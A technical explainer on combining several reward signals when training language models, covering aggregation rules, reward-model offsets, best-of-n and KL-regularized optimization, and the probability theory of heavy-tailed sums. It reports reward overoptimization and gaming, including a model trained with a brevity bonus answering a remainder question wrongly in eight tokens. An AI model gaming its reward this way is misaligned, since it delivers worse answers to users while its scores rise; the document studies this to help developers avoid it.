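# Combining many reward signals: whether optimization pressure spreads or one component dominates

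## What is combined, and what does optimizing the combined score do?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text. It then writes responses, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. One score rarely covers everything developers want, so they often combine several scores into one. Optimizing the combined score may improve every component. But one component may account for nearly all of the increase, or every component may contain the same error, and in either case the combined score can rise while the responses get worse.

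Reward scores can be combined by simply adding them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero on the plain sum of a score for a correct final answer and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. For the later R1, the company added a score for language consistency, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, because the model tended to mix languages. The language score slightly reduced performance, but the company kept it because it made the reasoning more readable.

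Each score that goes into such a total is a component, and the aggregation rule is the function that turns these scores into a single number. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write this rule as $f(R_1,\dots,R_K)$ for $K$ components in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. The plain sum is one possible choice of $f$.

### Reward models and their errors

DeepSeek could check a mathematics answer by rule. For advice or a summary no such rule exists, and developers train a reward model instead, typically a language model whose last layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number. The training data are comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts can change, and the second answer is the preferred one.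 The Bradley–Terry model connects choices like this to scores:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

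This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts and between reward models. This is harmless when a reward model is used alone, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the minimum or the median across models is meaningless if each has its own offset. They add a training term that pulls the two rewards in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses ("toxic" or "not toxic") have no arbitrary offset.

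The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that score stands in for. A component's error is its score minus the true value of what it should measure. A brevity score that gives full marks to a short, wrong answer therefore has no error, because the answer is short.

### Optimizing a score

We write $S(x,y)$ for the combined score. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

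$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} S(x,y)$$

Best-of-$n$ selection doesn't retrain the model, but it changes the distribution of responses that reach the user. Researchers measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model's distribution. The divergence is at most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or 1.8 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The number of samples needed therefore grows rapidly as the divergence increases.

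Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The usual objective contains a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[S(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{S(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\lambda=1$, if one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 2.7.

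Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each response against others to the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ responses (16 per question for R1-Zero), and each receives an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\text{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}{\text{std}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the rest. Leaving out a clipping step that limits the size of each update, the objective is

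$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\,A_i\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the group. With several rewards, a standard approach, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets out, is to form the weighted sum first and compute the advantage afterwards. Information disappears at that step. Take two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights: a response that passes only the first gets the same advantage as one that passes only the second. *GDPO* (2026) identifies this collapse as a reason to doubt that plain GRPO suits multi-reward training at all.

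If any of these methods optimizes hard enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for many human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ("gold") reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later declined. For best-of-$n$ it followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, so the peak lies at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$.

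More comparison data raises the limit, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified model that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, D\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ is the KL budget. They confirmed this in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the limit by only about 40%. With returns this small, it is tempting to combine several imperfect scorers rather than perfect one.

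### Estimates, goals and criteria

People speak of "combining rewards" in at least three situations, and the differences matter for the choice of rule.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all estimate the same quantity, so if their scores disagree, at least one is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues built theirs from five models that differed only in the random seeds used in training.

Rewards for different goals measure different things, so their scores may diverge and all be accurate. A response can be helpful but unsafe, or correct but long-winded.

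A rubric is a weighted checklist. A language model acting as judge checks the response against each criterion separately, and the reward is usually the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight available. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation, and uses implicit aggregation for the case where the judge sees the whole list and returns one overall score. The criteria are parts of a single notion of quality, but some may be essential and others nearly worthless, and weights capture that difference only crudely.

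Averaging suits an ensemble because independent mistakes partly cancel. When the scores measure different goals, there may be no mistakes to cancel, and a high score on one goal can offset a low score on another. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has a 99% chance on one and 45% on the other. When these probabilities are converted back to Bradley–Terry rewards, both responses have the same sum, so training on the sum does not favour the balanced response. But if the two judgments are independent, the balanced response is good on both properties with probability 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the lopsided one.

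Other rules for combining an ensemble's scores work just as poorly when the scores measure different goals. The median protects an ensemble of three from one member's extreme score, but with three goals it would ignore the lowest score, which might be the one for safety. Subtracting the spread between scores makes sense when the spread reflects uncertainty, but across goals it would penalize a response for doing exceptionally well on one of them. The minimum of thirty yes-or-no criteria is zero unless a response meets all thirty. If no response in a GRPO group does, they all get the same score and the group provides no training signal.

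With rubrics, the worry about averaging is called compensation, which means making up for a failed criterion by scoring well on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, points out that under a weighted sum, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn only as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated, which takes almost no skill.

### Each component's share of the gain

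To say whether one component dominates, one needs a measure. Let the combined score be a weighted sum,

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k$$

and let $\Delta r_k$ be the change in component $k$'s average score between the starting responses and the optimized ones. Provided the sum has risen, the component's share of the gain is

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{w_k\,\Delta r_k}{\sum_{j} w_j\,\Delta r_j}$$

The shares add up to 100%. A component that got worse has a negative share, so the others together exceed 100%. Suppose correctness and brevity have equal weights, and correctness falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while brevity rises from 0.20 to 0.90. The brevity share is 117% and the correctness share is −17%. Per-prompt offsets don't affect the shares as long as the prompts are the same before and after, because the offsets cancel.

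Gao and colleagues did a similar calculation for a single proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the gain in the proxy divides between them in proportion to their variances. For example, if the true reward has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, three quarters of each point gained on the proxy is a gain in true reward. In that model, optimizing the proxy never lowers the true reward, so the model can't explain the decline they observed. Errors with heavier tails are one possible explanation.

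Criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence on the combined score. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain as a judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average for responses that fail it. A criterion's influence is its weight times this gain. With Mistral-7B as judge, the gain averaged about 22 points across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal weights, a criterion one standard deviation above the average would therefore have about two and a half times the influence of a criterion one standard deviation below it.

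The formula also helps interpret a criterion's share of the gain. If the judge's scoring habits stay fixed, a criterion's contribution to the rise in the combined score is its weight, times its reward gain, times the increase in the fraction of responses that truly meet it. If the score rises by more than that, the excess is error, because responses are being given points they haven't earned. A large share is not a problem in itself, for example when correctness supplies 90% of the gain and the answers really are correct more often.

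### A small example

Suppose three reward models score four responses to one prompt, each trying to estimate the true reward in the last column.

| Response | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Best-of-4 on the mean selects C, and on the minimum it selects B, which is the best response. The mean selects C only because Scorer 3 overrates it by ten points. If Scorer 3 had given C a 3, C's mean would be 2.7 and B would win.

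Choosing C instead of a response drawn at random from the four raises the mean score from 4 to 6 but lowers the true reward from 3.5 to 3, a small example of overoptimization. Scorer 3 accounts for 129% of the gain in mean score, Scorer 1 for −8% and Scorer 2 for −21%. If B had been chosen, the shares would have been 50%, 25% and 25%.

This doesn't prove that the minimum is the better rule. Subtracting 5 from all of Scorer 3's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry model's preference probabilities unchanged. The ranking by the mean also stays the same, but the minimum becomes 1 for B and 2 for C, so the bad response wins under both rules.

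The table shows an extreme error, in which one component misjudges a response so badly that its score alone decides the total. A shared error is a mistake that all components make in the same direction on the same response, so combining them doesn't remove it. If all three scorers had given C a 7, it would have won under both the mean and the minimum. Unequal ease means one component is easier to satisfy than the rest, so optimization raises that component's score first, even if every score is accurate.

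All three occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that one ensemble member scored positively, an error the rest of the ensemble could dampen. They also show a wordy reply that failed to address the request but got positive scores from every member. Unequal ease appears in work by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model on correctness plus a bonus for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the model answered "1" in an eight-token response. When trained on correctness alone, the same model worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an AI agent, describes the same hazard in a five-part reward. One term was correctness, and the other four rewarded behaviour such as avoiding redundant steps, which is often easier to display than a correct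 answer is to reach. More accurate scorers would not have helped in either case, because the brevity bonus and the behaviour terms could be perfectly accurate and still draw the training away from correct answers.

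## When a sum of scores is very high, is one component responsible or all of them?

In the small example, one scorer's extreme error decided the ranking by mean. Whether high totals usually arise this way depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. Suppose $K$ components have scores $X_1,\dots,X_K$ that vary from response to response, are independent and identically distributed, and have sum $S$. Optimization favours responses with a large $S$, so we need to know what the separate scores look like when $S$ exceeds a high threshold $x$.

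When a sum of scores is very high and its components have light-tailed distributions, every component is typically somewhat above its usual level. For most heavy-tailed distributions, one component accounts for nearly all the excess, and the others look like scores from an ordinary response. Neither pattern shows how much of the excess is true quality, which depends on how the tails of quality and error compare.

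The tail of a distribution is $\bar F(x)=P(X>x)$, the chance that a score $X$ exceeds $x$. A score is light-tailed if the average of $e^{sX}$ is finite for some $s>0$, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every $s>0$.

### The likeliest way to reach a high total

Write the tail as $\bar F(x)=e^{-\Lambda(x)}$, so that a larger $\Lambda$ means a rarer score. With two components, the chance that one scores about $z$ and the other makes up the remaining $x-z$ is roughly

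$$e^{-[\Lambda(z)+\Lambda(x-z)]}$$

The most likely split has the smallest sum in the brackets. Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017) use this reasoning in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* to explain why light-tailed components share a large total equally.

A score reaches a high value $z$ with probability of about $e^{-\Lambda(z)}$, and for a Gaussian score $\Lambda(z)$ grows like $z^2/2$. If two components split a total of 10 equally, their $\Lambda$ values sum to $5^2/2+5^2/2=25$. If one component supplies the whole total, the sum is 50, so the equal split is likelier by a factor of about $e^{25}$. For a heavy-tailed score with $\Lambda(z)=\sqrt z$ and a total of 100, the sum is 14.1 for an equal split and 10 for a single large score, so the single large score is about 60 times as likely.

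The exponential distribution, with $\Lambda(z)=z$, lies on the border between one component dominating and all of them contributing, because the components' $\Lambda$ values have the same sum however the total is split. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) shows that if two exponential scores have a known total, the fraction that comes from either one is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

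Equal sharing also holds for many light-tailed components at once. If the average of the scores is extremely high, every score is close to that average with probability close to one. Broniatowski and Cao (2013), in *Light tails*, call this the "democratic localization principle". For a less extreme average $m$, each score follows a "tilted" version of its original distribution, with density proportional to $e^{tz}p(z)$, where $p$ is the original density and $t$ is chosen to make the mean equal $m$. All components shift by the same amount.

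Tail weight is a slightly imperfect guide to which pattern occurs. Lehtomaa compares two light-tailed densities, one proportional to $e^{-z-\sqrt z}$ and the other to $e^{-z+\sqrt z}$. The first has the thinner tail, yet its large totals come from a single large score, while the second splits a large total evenly. The pattern depends on whether the logarithm of the density curves upward (one large score) or downward (an even split) far out. For Gaussian, lognormal and power-law scores, this test agrees with the division into light and heavy tails, so the exceptions matter mainly for tails close to exponential.

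### The single big jump

Probabilists call the lopsided pattern the principle of a single big jump. It holds for subexponential distributions, which Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, define by two conditions:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{\bar F(x+y)}{\bar F(x)}=1\ \text{ for every } y,\qquad \lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{P(X_1+\dots+X_K>x)}{K\,\bar F(x)}=1\ \text{ for every } K$$

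The left condition means that moving a very high threshold by a fixed amount hardly changes the chance of passing it. The right condition means that the sum is about $K$ times as likely as a single score to pass the threshold.

The largest of $K$ independent scores also exceeds a high threshold $x$ with probability close to $K\bar F(x)$. For scores that are never negative, the definition therefore means that the sum exceeds a high threshold about as often as the maximum does (Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, 2005, *The principle of a single big jump*). Power laws, lognormal distributions and distributions with tails such as $e^{-\sqrt x}$ belong to this class.

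Theorem 2 of Armendáriz and Loulakis describes all the scores, not only the largest. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of one score, and let $\nu_x$ be the distribution of a score that we know to exceed $x$. Let $\mu_{K,x}$ be the joint distribution of the $K$ scores given that $S>x$, and let $T$ be the operation that swaps the largest score into last place. Then

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\ \sup_{x\ge q_K}\ \big\|\,\mu_{K,x}\circ T^{-1}-\mu^{K-1}\times\nu_x\,\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}=0$$

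Here $q_K$ is a threshold that depends on the number of components, and the total variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total is high enough, $K-1$ of the scores are practically indistinguishable from ordinary independent draws, and the remaining score behaves like a draw that exceeded $x$ on its own. Each component is the large one with probability $1/K$. A companion result covers a fixed $K$ with $x$ going to infinity, and that version applies to an ensemble of five.

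The proof, given here for scores that are never negative, compares two ways of generating scores. Filtering draws $K$ ordinary scores and keeps them only if their sum $S$ exceeds $x$. Planting picks a component at random, gives it a score above $x$, and draws the rest as usual. Relative to ordinary draws, filtering multiplies the probability of a set of scores by $1/P(S>x)$ if the sum exceeds $x$, and by zero otherwise. Planting multiplies it by $N/(K\bar F(x))$, where $N$ is the number of scores above $x$.

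Because the scores are subexponential, the two denominators are nearly equal. The numerators differ only if two or more scores exceed $x$, or if the sum exceeds $x$ although no single score does. The probability that two or more scores exceed $x$ is at most $\tfrac{K(K-1)}{2}\bar F(x)^2$, which is negligible beside $K\bar F(x)$. The probability that the sum exceeds $x$ but no single score does is also negligible, because the sum exceeds $x$ whenever the maximum does, and the two have almost the same probability of exceeding $x$. Filtering and planting therefore give nearly the same distribution.

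How high must the total be before this picture applies? For power-law scores with finite variance, Chong and Borovkov (2025), in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables*, set out an approximation that covers the whole range. With scores rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1,

$$P(S>x)\approx \bar\Phi\big(x/\sqrt K\big)+K\bar F(x)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the tail of the standard normal distribution. The normal term describes totals that build up from many small contributions, and the other term describes a single jump. If $\bar F(x)$ falls like $x^{-a}$, the jump takes over at about $\sqrt{(a-2)\ln K}$ standard deviations of the total. With $a=3$ that is 2.1 standard deviations for 100 components and 1.3 for five, though the formula is meant for large $K$ and is only a rough guide at five.

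Physicists call this changeover condensation. For tails of the form $e^{-x^{\alpha}}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums* (2025) locates it at a critical total, where the function describing how fast the probability falls has a corner.

### Five components

The table compares five independent components under three distributions. Each row uses the total that a random response exceeds once in 200,000 draws, so the rows are comparable. This is severe selection: best-of-$n$ with 200,000 samples has a KL divergence of about 11 nats by the formula given earlier.

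| Distribution of each score | Total exceeded once in 200,000 draws | Average share of the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | 9.9 | 32% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 21.5 | 46% |
| Pareto, $P(X>z)=z^{-3}$ for $z\ge 1$ | about 106 | about 94% |

In the Gaussian case, once the total $s$ is known, each score is normal with mean $s/5$ and variance $4/5$. At a total of 9.9, each score averages about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The largest of the five is ahead by chance, on average 1.16 above the mean of the five. This gap doesn't grow with the total, so the largest score's share of the total falls towards one fifth as selection gets harder.

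Exponential scores divide a total as randomly as possible. If you divide each score by the sum, the five fractions have the same distribution as the pieces of a stick broken at four random points, a fact used in *On the probability of forming polygons from a broken stick* (2021). CrowdMath (2018), in *The Broken Stick Project*, gives a short derivation of the average length of the longest piece. Sort the pieces from longest to shortest, and let $g_i$ be the difference between the $i$-th piece and the next (the last difference is the shortest piece itself). The pieces add up to one, so

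$$g_1+2g_2+3g_3+4g_4+5g_5=1$$

By symmetry each of the five terms averages $1/5$, and so $g_i$ averages $\tfrac{1}{5i}$. The longest piece is the sum of all the differences, and its average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15\right)\approx 0.457$$

The largest of five exponential scores averages 46% of the sum, and the others average 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. CrowdMath's variance formula gives the largest share a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. These figures don't depend on the total, so they are the same for an ordinary response and a one-in-a-million response. A share of nearly half is therefore not, by itself, evidence that selection has pushed one component further than the others.

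In the Pareto case, the four smaller scores keep their ordinary average of 1.5 each, for a total of 6, and the largest contributes the other 100. If the sum rises to 1,000, the four still contribute about 6, and the largest contributes more than 99% of the sum.

### Averaging and the power-law tail

Developers usually average an ensemble instead of adding up its scores. Suppose each of $K$ members has a tail that falls like $t^{-a}$, where $a$ is the tail index and a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. The mean exceeds $t$ exactly when the sum exceeds $Kt$, so

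$$P(\text{mean}>t)=P(S>Kt)\approx K\,\bar F(Kt)\approx K\,(Kt)^{-a}=K^{1-a}\,t^{-a}$$

The step from the sum to a single score is a standard result for fixed $K$ and large $t$, which Djehiche and Svensson (2007) state in *Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Factor Models*. For the mean to exceed $t$, one member now has to reach $Kt$, which is $K^a$ times less likely than reaching $t$. But any of the $K$ members could do this, which multiplies the probability by $K$.

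Averaging five members with $a=3$ makes a score above a given high level $5^2=25$ times rarer. The exponent stays at 3, so doubling the level still makes such a score eight times rarer. A standard Gaussian score exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws, and the mean of five such scores exceeds 3 roughly 140 million times less often. With the $a=3$ power law, making high scores even a million times rarer would take 1,000 members. If $a=1$, averaging doesn't make extreme values rarer, and if $a<1$ it makes them more common.

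Averaging looks more useful if we fix a probability and compare the scores exceeded with that probability. Far out in the tail of a power law, the score that the mean of five members exceeds with a given small probability is $5^{-2/3}$, or 34%, of the score that a single member exceeds with the same probability. For Gaussian scores the ratio is $1/\sqrt5$, or 45%, so by this measure averaging shrinks extreme power-law scores more than Gaussian ones. However, a very high mean of power-law scores still comes from one member with a very high score.

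### Unequal weights and unequal tails

A developer who distrusts a component may give it a small weight. If the component has a power-law tail, its weighted score exceeds $x$ with probability

$$P(wX>x)=\bar F(x/w)\approx w^a\,x^{-a}$$

The weight changes the constant in front and leaves the exponent alone.

When all the components have the same tail index, the weights determine which one is likely to make the jump. Gourieroux, Lu and Robert (2025), in *The Causal-Noncausal Tail Processes*, study price bubbles with a model in which each value of a time series is a weighted sum of independent power-law shocks. Given that the value is extreme, the chance that term $j$ is responsible is

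$$p_j=\frac{|w_j|^{a}}{\sum_k |w_k|^{a}}$$

For three components with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $a=3$, these chances are 78%, 17% and 5%, so the component with half the weight is responsible for more than three quarters of the extreme totals. With two terms, Gourieroux and colleagues show that each term's share of a large total tends to either 0 or 1. The 78% is therefore how often the first component makes up nearly all of an extreme total. Averaged over many extreme responses, the shares may look reasonably balanced even though a single component makes up nearly all of each response's score.

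If the tail indices differ, the component with the smallest index dominates at high enough totals, whatever its weight. The total required may be very high, but cutting the component's weight raises it only a little. For example, with a standard Gaussian component of weight 1 and a Pareto component with $a=3$ and weight 0.05, the Pareto term becomes more likely than the Gaussian term to exceed a given level once that level passes about 4.7. Cutting the Pareto weight to 0.01 raises this crossover only to about 5.7, because the Gaussian tail falls so steeply there.

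Light-tailed components needn't contribute equally either. For Gaussian scores, as Gao and colleagues calculate, each component's expected share of the excess is proportional to the variance of its weighted score, so a component with twice the standard deviation of another contributes four times as much. The imbalance is greater when the tails have different shapes. Asmussen and colleagues show that if two components have tails $e^{-x^3}$ and $e^{-x^2}$, the most likely split is the one at which both tails are falling at the same relative rate. For a total of 100, the component with the thinner tail contributes about 8 and the other about 92. As the total rises, the thinner-tailed component's fraction of the total shrinks towards zero, so the same component dominates every time, without any freak score.

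### Components that depend on one another

Real reward models score the same response, and ensemble members often share training data, so their scores are seldom independent. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, study scores that become independent once some background quantity is known. They find conditions under which the probability that the sum exceeds a high threshold $x$ is still close to the sum of the separate probabilities $P(X_k>x)$. Roughly, background values that make large scores much more likely must be rare enough.

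In one example, each component is the sum of its own term and a shared term, $X_k=\xi_k+\eta$, both with power-law tails. If the component's own term has the heavier tail, the single-jump result still holds, and an extreme total comes from one component. If the shared term has the heavier tail, extreme totals come from $\eta$, and all the components rise together.

In an intermediate case, two scores have tails $e^{-x^{\beta}}$ with the same random exponent $\beta$, uniform between 0 and 1. A small $\beta$ makes both tails very heavy. The formulas of Foss and Richards imply that in about one eighth of the cases with a very high sum, each score exceeds the threshold on its own. If $\beta$ has a positive lower limit, a very high sum again comes from a single big jump.

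Djehiche and Svensson show how the number of components affects whether shared or individual terms cause a high total. When $K$ components contain the same shared term, their sum contains it $K$ times, while large jumps in the individual terms occur one at a time. If the shared term has tail index 5 and the individual terms have index 3, the shared term is the main cause of high totals well below the order of $K^2$, and individual jumps are the main cause well above it. For the mean of the components, the changeover is at a score of order $K$. A larger ensemble therefore widens the range of high scores caused mainly by the shared term.

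### Scores with a maximum

All of these limits let the total grow without bound, but many components are bounded. A rubric criterion may award only 0 or 1, and a developer may clip a reward model's output. The single big jump then applies only over a finite range.

Chong and Borovkov analyze sums of many power-law scores, each clipped at a cap $c$ that is high compared with the sum's ordinary fluctuations. Their motivation is insurance, where a reinsurer pays the part of each month's claims above a set amount. When the total is noticeably below $c$, one large score is responsible, just as it would be without clipping. A total between $c$ and $2c$ takes two large scores, a total between $2c$ and $3c$ takes three, and so on.

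A fixed cap makes every component light-tailed in the formal sense, but one component can still account for most of the total in the range that selection reaches. As a rough example, if the five Pareto scores from the table are clipped at 20, at least one reaches the cap about once in 1,600 draws. The total is then typically near 26, with 77% from one component. Two reach the cap together about once in 6.4 million draws, for a total near 45, and each supplies about 45% of it. The total reaches its maximum of 100 only when all five are at the cap and contribute equally. Whether capping is a good remedy also depends on what it does to correct high scores.

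With pass-or-fail criteria, no single score can jump to an extreme value, because a criterion can add at most its weight. But a heavily weighted or easy criterion can still supply most of the gain.

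## How do KL-regularized training and best-of-n selection divide pressure among components?

The results so far describe responses whose total reward passes a high threshold. Training with a KL penalty can instead change the probability of every response, and it is penalized for the overall change. If the components are independent under the starting model, the best policy shifts each one separately.

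### A separate tilt for each component

For a weighted sum $S=\sum_k w_k r_k$ and a KL coefficient of $\lambda$, the exact solution described earlier is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{S(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{S/\lambda}\big]$$

To see why no other policy does better, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

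The term $\lambda\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence on the right is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so $e^{S/\lambda}$ splits into one factor $e^{w_k r_k/\lambda}$ per component. If the component scores are independent under the starting model, their joint density is also a product, and each component's density $p_k$ changes on its own:

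$$p_k^*(r)\propto p_k(r)\,e^{w_k r/\lambda}$$

Each component moves as if the developer had optimized it alone with a KL coefficient of $\lambda/w_k$, so at a fixed $\lambda$, a large gain in one component doesn't reduce the gains in the others. But the components compete if the developer adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the total divergence at a target, because when one component uses much of that divergence, the developer has to raise $\lambda$ for all of them.

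For a Gaussian component with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the tilt raises the mean by $w_k\sigma_k^2/\lambda$ and leaves the variance alone. Multiplying by the weight gives the component's contribution to the combined score, so the gain divides in the same proportions as a high Gaussian total:

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

If three components have equal weights and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3, the third accounts for $9/11$, or 82%, of both the gain and the KL divergence, and the other two account for 9% each. These shares don't depend on $\lambda$, so a stronger penalty shrinks the total gain without making it more balanced. A component can therefore dominate just because its scores are more spread out, even without a heavy tail or an error.

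If the Gaussian components are correlated, the share becomes $w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Best-of-$n$ gives exactly the same shares for every $n$, because it selects on $S$ alone and each component's expected score is linear in $S$. A property with zero weight also changes if it is correlated with $S$, so responses can get longer even if no component rewards length.

### An exponential component

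For other distributions, the variance formula is accurate only when the tilt is small. For example, a Gaussian and an exponential component, both with weight 1 and variance 1, gain different amounts. The Gaussian's mean rises by $1/\lambda$. Tilting makes the exponential density $e^{-r}$ proportional to $e^{-(1-1/\lambda)r}$, whose mean is $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$, so the exponential's mean rises by $1/(\lambda-1)$.

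| KL coefficient $\lambda$ | Gaussian gain | Exponential gain | Exponential share | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 53% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 67% | 0.43 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 83% | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 92% | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 96 |

At $\lambda=10$ the two components gain almost equally, as expected from their equal variances. As $\lambda$ falls towards 1, the exponential gain grows without limit while the Gaussian gain only approaches 1. At $\lambda=1$ and below, the objective has no maximum. In general, the gain of an exponential component with standard deviation $\sigma$ and weight $w$ diverges at $\lambda=w\sigma$, so halving the weight halves that threshold. A real reward model can't return infinite scores, so in practice training would push towards the highest scores it can reach.

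The last column shows that the divergence requires a large KL. A developer who holds the KL at 8 nats limits the gain on the exponential component to about 10. A fixed KL budget does not limit the gain on a heavy-tailed component.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

If a component is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{w r/\lambda}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, so no tilted optimum exists however strong the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for any heavy-tailed starting distribution of rewards with a finite mean. For any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some other distribution has a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting one below $\varepsilon$ (Theorem 1).

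The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Rewards of at least $t$ now occur a fraction $c/t$ of the time, which adds about $c$ or more to the mean. With $\Lambda(t)=-\log\bar F(t)$ as before, the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\Big[\Lambda(t)+\log\frac{c}{t}\Big]$$

For a heavy tail, $\Lambda(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the divergence for $c=10$.

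| Starting distribution | Rewards above 1,000 raised to 1% | Rewards above 1,000,000 raised to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, $P(X>z)=z^{-3}$ for $z\ge1$ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

Each change raises the mean reward by 10 to 15. With the Pareto distribution, rarer and more extreme rewards make the same increase cheaper.

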